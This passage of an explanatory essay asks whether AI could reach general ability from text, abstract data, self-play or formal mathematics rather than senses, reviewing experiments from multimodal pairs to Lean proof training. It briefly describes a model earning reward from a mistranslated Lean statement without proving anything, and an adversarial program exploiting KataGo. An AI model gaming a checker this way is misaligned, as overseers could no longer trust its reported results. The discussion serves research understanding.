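A fair test needs two models of the same size and design, trained with the same computing power on the same information. One gets part of the information as images or sound, and the other gets all of it as text. Both then answer questions posed only in words or numbers. Hardly any experiments meet all these conditions. Most give one model extra pictures, and therefore extra information. The experiments below test only pictures, not sound.

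### The equal-information argument

Chalmers accepts that sensing helps people with other tasks, since picturing a problem can help with mathematics. He expects no such benefit for a powerful enough language model. Someone could spell out all of a multimodal model's training images as text and train a text-only model of similar size and design on the result. A powerful model could translate between the two formats almost trivially, so it should be able to learn the same things from either.

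He compares the text-only model to Mary in her black and white room. Seeing red might help an ordinary person in her position answer questions about colour that were too difficult before, but he thinks it might at best make an ideal reasoner faster.

He also pointed to GPT-4, which OpenAI tested on exams in 2023 with and without vision. The scores were usually the same or close. In OpenAI's report, both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. The version with vision scored higher on one school mathematics contest (60 out of 150, against 48) and lower on another (30 against 36). But OpenAI did not publish how it had trained the two versions, so this was not a controlled comparison, and the model is now old.

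The argument may fail for models with limited computing power. A colour photograph of 640 by 480 pixels takes 921,600 numbers to write out, but a model that cuts it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels handles it as 1,200 pieces. The text-only model would have to do far more computation per photograph and also learn which numbers belong to neighbouring pixels. Finzi and colleagues' chess models learned different amounts from the same games depending on the order of the record, so the form of the data can affect how much a real model learns. The form may also matter when data are scarce, because a model that has read little may not yet be able to translate between numbers and scenes.

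In practice, people don't describe photographs in full. They write captions such as "a dog on a beach", which leave out details like where the dog's shadow falls. A multimodal model could do better simply because it has more information, and Chalmers suggests this as a likely reason for GPT-4's small gains from vision. This advantage would matter a great deal to anyone building a text-only machine, though it wouldn't refute his argument.

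If Chalmers is right, a superintelligence could do without human-like senses, but that doesn't mean it could do without data from the world. The photographs spelled out as text would still have come from cameras. He is tentatively inclined to say that a text-only model that processes such files well is already sensing.

### Learning words from little text

Children learn words while looking at things, so pictures might help most when text is scarce. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas tested this in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024). They trained several kinds of language model on different amounts of text, with and without matching pictures, and tested what they had learned about words, such as which ones are similar in meaning. The pictures helped, but almost only when there was little text. Sometimes the benefit disappeared once the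 models could also learn from how words occur together in ordinary writing.

The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the best model in the first contest came within about 3% of human performance on a grammar test. That leaves little room for pictures to improve grammar, even when a model learns from this little text. The organisers also concluded that learning from several kinds of data is a separate challenge that current designs handle inefficiently.

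The second contest, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), had a multimodal track. Entrants could use unlimited images but still only 100 million words. The organisers tested the models on language alone and on pictures with text, and found that no entry beat their baseline models.

Multimodal models trained at this scale even tend to do worse than text-only ones on grammar. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) reduced this problem somewhat by averaging the parameters of a multimodal model with those of a text-only one. The cause may be the captions rather than the pictures. Only 50 million of the paper's 100 million training words were ordinary text, and the rest came from descriptions of images. A model probably learns less grammar from a caption like "man riding horse on beach" than from a sentence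 in a novel, and when the total number of words is fixed, every caption takes the place of other text.

### The same text, with pictures or with blanks

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed this confound in *More Than Seeing*. They trained six pairs of models from scratch on the same 250 billion tokens of text and the same collection of captioned and illustrated documents. One model in each pair received the images. The other received the same captions in the same order, but with a blank in place of every piece of every image. The models in the largest pair used 3 billion parameters for each token.

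The two versions predicted ordinary text almost equally well, differing by at most 0.13%. The table gives some scores for the largest pair. All of these tests used only text.

| Test | Trained with images | Trained with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 general language tests | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP+) | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 52.4 | 53.8 |
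| Logic and reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Social common sense (SIQA) | 63.0 | 58.7 |
| Average of six groups of spatial tasks | 44.3 | 39.9 |
| Building a tower of blocks (Blocksworld) | 27.6 | 21.0 |

Images made almost no difference to general language ability, and the model trained with blanks did better on the reasoning puzzles. The images helped most with spatial tasks, especially keeping track of where objects are, following routes and planning. In one task, the models had to stack ten blocks in a given order. The model trained with blanks stopped after placing three, while the one trained with images completed the tower in 18 correct actions on all four attempts. However, across all the block problems, the model trained with images broke the rules about twice as often, typically by trying to pick up a block with another on top.

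The spatial advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, and the scores varied a lot during training. The image-trained model gained 5.6 points between its last two checkpoints, more than its final lead of 4.4. Over all 13 checkpoints its lead averaged about 1.9 points, and at three of them the other model was very slightly ahead. The blanks themselves may also harm the model trained with them, because predicting captions for pictures it can't see teaches it to guess.

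Both models in this design get the same text, but the one that also gets images has more information. Images show where things are in far more detail than captions do, so the spatial gains are consistent with Chalmers's argument. Testing that argument would require a third model that received the images written out as numbers. The experiment still suggests that, in practice, a text-only model might have modestly weaker spatial skills.

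*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for general language ability, from an experiment with much more data. It compares models trained on text alone with models trained on the same text plus an equal amount of other data, including video and captioned images. The extra data barely changed performance on text. In the largest comparison, which added 520 billion tokens of multimodal data to 520 billion tokens of text, the extra data did improve answers to questions about pictures, after both models had further training on such questions.

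The effect of images may also depend on when a model receives them. In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025), researchers started training a billion-parameter model on text alone, then added images at different points. The model did best on nearly all the picture tests when they added images after 80% of the text training rather than at the end. A comparison that tries only one schedule could therefore miss a benefit.

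### The same words in a different form

Researchers can also give models the same words in different forms. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compares models that learned from pictures of document pages with models that learned from text extracted from the same documents. The models that learned from pictures consistently did better. But they also had more information, because text extraction discards figures and page layout and can garble equations.

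*See the Text* (2025) comes closer to comparing training data that contain the same information. The researchers further trained a multimodal model with 3 billion parameters on written instructions, either as plain text or as pictures of that text. On five plain-text tests, the model improved more after training on the pictures, which also took up far fewer tokens.

If this result holds up, it counts against applying Chalmers's argument to small models, because changing the form of the data made a difference even though the words stayed the same. But it is not evidence that seeing the world helps, because the pictures showed only writing, which a program can draw without a camera.

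### One puzzle as numbers or as a picture

In 2019 the engineer François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here is a tiny pair in the same style, first as numbers and then as a picture. The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right.

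```
Input          Output

3,0,0,0        0,0,0,3
3,3,0,0        0,0,3,3
0,0,0,0        0,0,0,0

■ □ □ □        □ □ □ ■
■ ■ □ □        □ □ ■ ■
□ □ □ □        □ □ □ □
```

The two versions contain exactly the same information, so ARC tests the argument better than captions do. Most people see the rule more easily in the picture. A language model reads the numbers as a single sequence, so two 3s that touch vertically are four places apart here and 30 places apart in the largest ARC grids.

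Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that researchers should treat the puzzles as images. Their system, VARC, places each grid on a larger canvas at a random position and size, then cuts the canvas into small square patches. A standard image network predicts the colour of every output cell. For each new puzzle, the network trains for about a minute on the two to four examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. It then predicts the answer from 510 random placements and submits the two most common results.

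The table compares VARC with two small systems that handle the grids as sequences of numbers. All three learned only from ARC puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original set, ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (sequence) | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM (sequence) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| VARC (image) | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% |
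| VARC, several networks combined | 73 million | 60.4% | 11.1% |

The average person scores about 60% on the first set. When Hu and colleagues removed the image-like features from VARC, its score on that set fell from 54.5% to 26.8%. Most of the difference came from giving the network each cell's row and column. Varying the size of the grids added another 6.2 points.

These results are good evidence that two-dimensional structure helps, but VARC never learned from photographs. Its canvas is a grid of numbers, and its knowledge that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows came from its design and from how the researchers varied the puzzles. Engineers could build the same features into a machine with no sensors. A person born blind can also tell by touch which tiles in a raised pattern are neighbours.

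General-purpose models can take puzzles as images or text, and they don't consistently do better with images. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), the same models described each puzzle's rule from images or from text, then applied it using text. Their scores were 3.2% higher on average when they had found the rule from images. Text worked better for applying a rule, because the model had to get each cell exactly right. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that three reasoning models did much worse overall when they received simpler ARC-style puzzles as images. They often misread the size of the grid.

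The layout of the text can matter as much as the choice between text and images. In a test from *Lost in the Grid* (2026), models had to read a marked cell in a grid. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct was right 62.1% of the time with images but only 27.5% with text. The text version put the mark in a second grid, which the model had to line up with the first. When the researchers put brackets around the cell instead, its text score rose to 85.8%. On the puzzles themselves, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 did about equally well with both formats, scoring 66.2% with text and 61.8% with images in the single-turn version. In the three other versions, the difference was at most four points, and in one of them images did better. This is roughly what Chalmers would predict for a powerful model.

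### A system that uses both

Land (2026), an independent researcher, combined the formats in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. His system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models read the grids as rows of numbers in eight attempts, view them as images in ten, and write a program that transforms the numbers in eleven. Three GPT-5.2 judges then each read all the attempts, and the system submits the two answers they rate highest. It solved 72.9% of the puzzles in a private test set kept by ARC Prize, which runs the contest. The next best system on the leaderboard solved 54.2%.

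Land also tallied which formats solved each public puzzle. Of the 130 test grids that received all 29 attempts, 108 had at least one correct attempt. Six of these were solved only by image attempts, seven only by programs, and two only by text attempts. One puzzle involved zooming in on a small region, and seven of the ten image attempts got it right, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the programs. Another required tracing a boundary, and only the programs solved it.

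So 102 of the 108 puzzles could be solved from the numbers, as text or code. Images had fewer attempts than the other two formats combined, so this count might understate their contribution. But Land chose the mix of formats using these same puzzles, partly because different formats worked on different puzzles, so the count might also overstate it. He also found that slightly distorted images worked better than perfect ones, possibly because models given a perfect image went back to reading it cell by cell.

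Land's score was the highest on the verified leaderboard when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026, but the system used both numbers and pictures, so the score doesn't show that either format works better. A later record would favour one format only if the model received the puzzles in that format alone. Even then, the three models Land used all accept images, so they may draw on what they learned from pictures when they read a grid of integers.

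### Comparing finished models

A simpler approach is to compare the best text-only models with the best multimodal ones on text-only tests. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its text-only model R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the AIME. OpenAI's o1, which accepts images, solved 79.2%. So a text-only model could match one of the strongest multimodal models of its time in mathematics.

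The comparison doesn't show how much images help, because the two models differed in many other ways. OpenAI has not published o1's size or training data, and either could have masked a benefit or harm from images. Different release dates also make models harder to compare. In the ARC-AGI-1 scores that Hu and colleagues collected, R1 got 15.8% and GPT-5 got 44.0%, but GPT-5 came out more than six months later. In the same list, o3-mini, which does not accept images, got 34.5%, while Claude 3.7, which does, got 21.2% with a limited allowance for reasoning.

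Customers also want models that can read screenshots and charts, so the companies with the most money tend to add vision whether or not it improves anything else. Their multimodal models may lead on text only because these companies can spend more on them. Matched pairs avoid these problems, but the models in them have so far been small. The largest models in *More Than Seeing* use 3 billion parameters for each token, while R1 uses 37 billion.

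## Can a system learn general skills from data that describe nothing?

Every model in those comparisons, whether or not it also trained on pictures, learned from text written by people who can see and hear. The strict form of the proposal would remove that text too. The closest experiments so far use abstract pretraining, in which a network first trains on data generated by a simple algorithm, such as sorted lists of random symbols.

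### Keeping track of a pile of letters

One kind of abstract data imitates a stack, a list in which "push" adds a letter and "pop" removes the newest one. A queue works the same way, except that "pop" removes the oldest letter. The table shows the same four instructions applied to both, with the newest letter on the right.

| Instruction | Stack | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| Push A | A | A |
| Push B | A, B | A, B |
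| Pop | A | B |
| Push C | A, C | B, C |

In training, the network reads a long series of random instructions and then has to list the letters that are left. The letters stand for nothing, so the network can learn only how to keep track of them.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried stacks and other kinds of abstract data, including sorting, removing repeated symbols, and sequences of correctly matched brackets. Their first experiments used very small networks and no text. In one test, a network read 30 pairs of symbols and had to name the partner of one of them. Networks with no abstract training got about 10% right, while those that had first learned to predict brackets got 98%. The benefit vanished when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each abstract sequence, so it had come from the order of the symbols, not their frequency.

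No single kind of data helped with everything. Training on brackets prepared networks well for finding a partner, and training on sequences from a cellular automaton prepared them well for adding numbers with their digits in reverse order. Jiang and colleagues then built a network from parts of two others. Its attention layers, which select the earlier symbols that matter for predicting the next one, came from a network that had learned to remove repeats, and its other main layers came from one that had learned the automaton. After further training on each of four tests, the combined network averaged 89%, compared with 57% for networks with no abstract training.

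The data in these tests describe nothing in the world, but the skills that improved don't involve the world either. To find out whether abstract data help with language, Jiang and colleagues trained larger networks briefly on such data and then on ordinary text. After about two million tokens of abstract data, a network needed only 55% as much web text as one without this warm-up to predict it equally well. The figure was 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics problems, though the mathematics needed a warm-up of ten million tokens.

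### Random rules on a grid

Lee and colleagues used a more varied source of abstract data, the neural cellular automaton. Each example starts with a 12-by-12 grid of random digits from 0 to 9. A tiny network with random weights sets each cell's next digit based on the current digits in that cell and its eight neighbours. Applying this rule to every cell at once, again and again, produces a series of grids. Each new example uses a new random rule. Lee and colleagues threw out any series that a standard compression program could shrink to half its size or less, because it was too regular to teach much.

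Each grid becomes 36 tokens, one for each square of two cells by two. A square holds four digits, so there are 10,000 possible tokens. A square with the digits 3, 0, 7 and 1 becomes token number 3 + 0×10 + 7×100 + 1×1,000 = 1,703. A language model then learns to predict the next token in the series. Memorising one rule would not help with the next example, so the model has to work out each rule from the grids it has already read.

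Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens. They then replaced each model's embeddings, discarding whatever it had stored about particular squares, and trained it on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

Their main measure was perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. For a text of n tokens, it is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

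Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before reading it, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

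The table gives the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion parameters after different warm-ups of equal length.

| Later training and test data | No warm-up | Automata | Brackets | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

Warming up on automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, and the models reached the final perplexity of models without a warm-up up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of text, about ten times as much data. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model at the start of training learns mostly shallow patterns from text, whereas automata train it to infer a hidden rule immediately. They also appeal to epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from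 data.

Reasoning improved much less. The share of GSM8K school mathematics problems that the models solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The share they solved on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%.

The researchers also found a plausible mechanism. If "A B" occurred earlier in a sequence and A has just occurred again, looking back at B helps predict what comes next. Small units inside the attention layers, called induction heads, do this. After training on the automata, models had 22 times as many units resembling induction heads as untrained models. Looking back in this way is just as useful in English as on a grid. But language models also develop induction heads from text, so the automata may only have helped these models develop them sooner.

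### Questions with several steps

A benefit can also fail to show up in perplexity. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, on the stack task and then on text. Finally, they trained the models to answer questions that take several steps. To say where a film's director was born, for example, a model has to find the director's name in one passage and the birthplace in another.

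The score, called F1, measures how well the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "New York City" and a model writes "New York", it gets 80 points out of 100. The stack task raised the smaller model's average by 3.9 points on a set of questions called MuSiQue. The gains were smaller on two other sets, and on one of these the larger model didn't improve. The warm-up hardly changed how well the models predicted ordinary text, though the larger one became slightly worse at it. The models improved on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that only compare two facts, such as which of two films is older.

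Models trained on the queue task did worse on these questions than models with no abstract training. Yet the queue and stack tasks use identical instructions and differ only in which letter "pop" removes. Both require keeping track of things, so it is hard to claim that the stack teaches this as a general ability. Shinnick and colleagues leave open what training on the stack changes inside the network.

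The stack task helped most when the model trained on it before any text, less when it came partway through, and not at all afterwards. Shinnick and colleagues also found that timing mattered in an artificial test, where a model had to follow a chain of up to four links through a shuffled list. Stack training before text helped the model learn the longest chains faster, while stack training after text left it worse at them than training on text alone. The abstract data therefore seem to affect how a network learns from text, rather than add a skill to a finished model.

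### Repeating the experiments

Michael Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on brackets before text let it reach the same performance with 33% less text, but that figure came from a single training run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested brackets with six European languages and ran each setup three times from different random starting points. Among the smallest models, 20 of the 48 setups improved in all three runs, six got worse in all three, and the other 22 improved in some runs and got worse in others. English benefited most reliably, with seven of its eight setups improving in all three runs.

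Larger models still benefit a little. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found that a warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten language tests by 1.3 points in a model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.6 in one with 7 billion. The smaller model reached a given score after 63 billion tokens of text, but needed more than 84 billion without the warm-up. Grammar scores didn't reliably improve, although many researchers had assumed that brackets teach something like grammar because clauses nest inside each other as brackets do. The models more often got better at repeating a list of words from much earlier in a text, which again suggests that they had learned to look back.

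Two of Yamaguchi and colleagues' results count against the proposal. Removing repeats was among the most useful tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but in theirs it lowered the average score by 7.2 points, so success in small models is a poor guide to what will work in larger ones. The gain from brackets also shrank to 0.2 points when the later training used code and mathematics but no web text, which is presumably how a machine of pure symbols would be trained. But the ten tests were all in English, so they could have missed an improvement in programming.

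Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, offer a more mundane explanation for much of the benefit. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got 5.4% lower perplexity from the automata. They then reduced the typical size of the embeddings' random starting values from 1 to 0.02. This alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the automata then made no difference. Lee and colleagues had checked whether better starting values could explain their results and concluded that they couldn't, but they don't report trying this change.

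With better starting values, abstract data still helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. Even at 100 million, abstract data helped only when it was added to the text training. When Stern and colleagues fixed the total amount of computing, models predicted text better if all of it went to repeated training on the same 100 million tokens than if any went to abstract data.

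Stern and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the finding that automata are a better warm-up than text. Researchers usually reset part of the training procedure between the warm-up and the main training. They found that this reset harmed models warmed up on text, so the earlier comparison may have put text at a disadvantage.

The models also got worse at predicting automata and brackets as soon as text training began. Mixing these data into the text throughout training prevented this decline but did not significantly improve predictions of text.

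Stern and colleagues didn't test the stack task, and their largest model had under a billion parameters. They mostly measured how well models predict text, which hardly changed in Shinnick and colleagues' experiments either. The gains on multi-step questions may therefore be real, but they need to be reproduced in larger models and with different starting values.

### Learning from the rules of a game

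In all the language experiments, the models learned about the world from ordinary text after the warm-up. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, had no such stage. The team gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, including which moves are legal, what each move does to the board, and who has won at the end. They also designed the format in which its network received the board. They gave it no human games or advice on strategy.

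AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two things, a probability for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). At first both are nearly random. Before each move, the program uses the rules to explore hundreds of continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. This search usually finds better moves than the network alone would suggest. After the game, training makes the following sum smaller for each position:

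(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over every legal move a

Here z is the actual result (1, 0 or −1), p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player then won, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the value. The second part brings the network's probabilities closer to the results of its search, so the next search starts from better probabilities and finds better moves.

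AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also beat the leading shogi program and its own predecessor at Go. This is the best evidence that a system can become superhuman without human examples or sensor data.

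But the researchers had to train a separate network from scratch for each game. The training method was general, but the chess player it produced could not play Go. The method also depends on conditions that few other activities meet: the rules determine exactly what every move does, a program can play millions of games quickly, and each game ends in an undisputed result. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict the consequences of moves for itself, but it still had to practise in the games.

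Learning by self-play can leave a program with weaknesses even in the game it practices. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly by playing itself. The new program won over 97% of its games against KataGo, using odd tactics that ordinary amateurs can beat. KataGo had presumably encountered few of the resulting positions in training, because a sensible opponent would avoid them.

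### Problems that a model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, extends self-play from board games to programming. One language model both invents problems and solves them. It may have to predict a short program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

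The model receives one reward for each correct solution and another for setting problems of the right difficulty. If it solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for inventing that problem is 1 − s. Problems it never solves give no reward. A problem it solves a quarter of the time gives a reward of 0.75, while one it always solves gives 0. This pushes the model towards problems it can barely solve.

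This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on code.

But the "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had already trained on trillions of tokens of text and code, including much mathematics, so self-practice may partly have brought out abilities it already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a related model random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families did not respond this way, and *Absolute Zero* didn't use random rewards, so this result doesn't show that the gains in *Absolute Zero* weren't real.

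The method would also be hard to start without a trained model. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a random game of chess eventually has a result to learn from. An untrained network that produces random characters would rarely write a program that runs, so it would rarely earn a reward. Someone could begin with a much simpler programming language, in which most random programs do something, but the network would still be learning only about programs.

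### What carries over to language

Lee and colleagues also trained a model only on automata, with no text, and measured how well it predicted web pages. The two kinds of data have different tokens, so for each passage they replaced every distinct word or part of a word with an arbitrary token from the automata. This left only the pattern of which tokens recur and where. Early in training, the model's predictions of these passages improved slightly. Later, further improvement on automata no longer improved its predictions of text.

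The small improvement is about what one would expect from data with structure but no content. A token that has occurred recently is likely to occur again, and what followed it last time may well follow it again. This is true of grids, brackets and English, so a network can learn it from any of them. Following a chain of links is an equally general skill. But a network could not learn from any automaton that "water" is more likely than "gravel" after "a glass of", because that depends on what people drink.

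Lee and colleagues hope researchers will one day train models entirely on abstract data and then teach them meanings from a small, carefully chosen body of text. Better reasoning might let a machine learn more from each page, but nobody has shown how small that body of text could be.

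## Could mathematics and code lead to general ability?

If a machine had to learn from a small, carefully chosen body of text, mathematics would be an obvious choice, because a computer can check a proof without knowing everyday facts such as whether ice sinks. Some researchers and companies go further and argue that a machine trained on mathematics and code, with a computer checking its work, could become generally intelligent. Of the plans people are seriously pursuing, this is probably the closest to a superintelligence built on symbols.

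### The mathematics-first argument

*A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) makes the best-known case that mathematics and code could lead to general ability. Christian Szegedy, then a computer scientist at Google, proposed an "autoformalization" system to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language that a computer can check. In a 2019 draft of the paper, he predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within ten years, and thought the best chance of this was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

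He counts as mathematics anything people can specify precisely, including whether a program does what it should and what follows from a model in physics. The branches of mathematics call for very different methods and intuitions. He argues that if a system could learn to reason in virtually any of them, it could probably learn any of the sciences too, "once they are formalized precisely".

Szegedy thinks a system that only proves formal statements would be harder to build than one that also reads mathematical texts. People have formalised only a tiny part of mathematics, so the system would run short of statements to prove. If it invented its own definitions, people would struggle to decipher the results. Someone would also have to formalise each new subject by hand before the system could work on it. A system that both reads and proves could improve at both together, because better reasoning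 would help it fill the gaps that authors leave in their proofs, and better translation into formal language would give it more statements to practise on.

The company Harmonic describes its aim as "mathematical superintelligence", and its *One month in* gives the long-term goal as "verifying all of the world's reasoning". Its system, Aristotle, writes proofs that a computer checks, and reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*, the same architecture can support engineering, scientific research and code that needs no human verification.

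The argument depends on three premises:

1. A computer can check proofs without help from people or sensors.
2. These checks can provide a practically unlimited training signal.
3. Reasoning learned this way carries over to other subjects.

### Training against a proof checker

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which people can write both statements and proofs. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

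```
theorem sum_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if m is twice some number a, and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice some number c. The last three lines prove this by taking a and b from the assumptions, setting c to a + b, and using `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, to confirm that m + n = 2 × (a + b).

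A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to let a false proof past the others.

A training loop built on this works as follows:

1. A person or a translation program supplies a formal statement.
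2. The model writes several attempted proofs.
3. Lean checks each attempt.
4. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0.
5. Training adjusts the model so that attempts like the accepted ones become more likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the theorem above. Lean accepts the two that use a + b as the number c and rejects the six that use a × b, so the average reward is 0.25. One common training method subtracts this average from each reward, so the accepted proofs count as +0.75 and the rejected ones as −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every proof counts as 0 and the model learns nothing. The training signal is therefore unlimited only if a person or program keeps supplying statements of the right difficulty.

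The checker also can't verify that a statement means what people intended. If a translator mistakenly wrote the conclusion as "∃ c, m + n = c", any two numbers would satisfy it. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the model would be rewarded without proving anything about even numbers. Szegedy foresaw that a system could train on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse. One of his remedies was to discard any statement that the system could prove without the earlier results that the original paper relied on.

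Szegedy was largely right about translation, which has improved enormously since then. In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that they had perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems. In November 2026, the company Axiom announced that its programs had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of checked code (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*).

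### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

The first version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, came closer to the symbols-only proposal than almost anything since. A program generated random geometric figures as lists of symbols, deduced facts about them, and worked backwards from each fact to extract a proof. The researchers used about 100 million of these examples to train a language model from scratch, without any proofs written by people. The system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, about as many as an average gold medallist would. However, people had written its rules of deduction, and it could only do geometry.

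AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covered more of mathematics. It combined AlphaZero's method of search and self-improvement with Lean, which it used in place of a game's rules. Its network first learned from code and mathematical text. Another model then translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove these, which could be useful even when a problem had been mistranslated.

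At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. The paper on this result appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to a timeline from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

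By then, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 contest by writing their proofs in English. A contributor to the Lean community's chat archive points out that OpenAI did this without any formal environment and apparently without rewards that a program could verify, and adds that research groups now simply teach language models to write Lean code. This is awkward for the mathematics-first argument that mathematics will produce general ability, because these models already had broad abilities before they became good at mathematics.

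### The results of 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best system solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A program can check answers to these problems against a key, so a high score doesn't show that the model can write a complete proof.

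A more direct test came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an unreleased model's results on open problems. A result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release included 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of these groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so even if every claim is correct, the model fully solved about 6% of them.

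Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean by the end of November. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports 162 of 722 manuscripts, a much lower share. The two figures are probably compatible, since 42% of the 372 main results is about 156 and many results have more than one manuscript. More than half of the main results therefore still depend on human readers to check them, and some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

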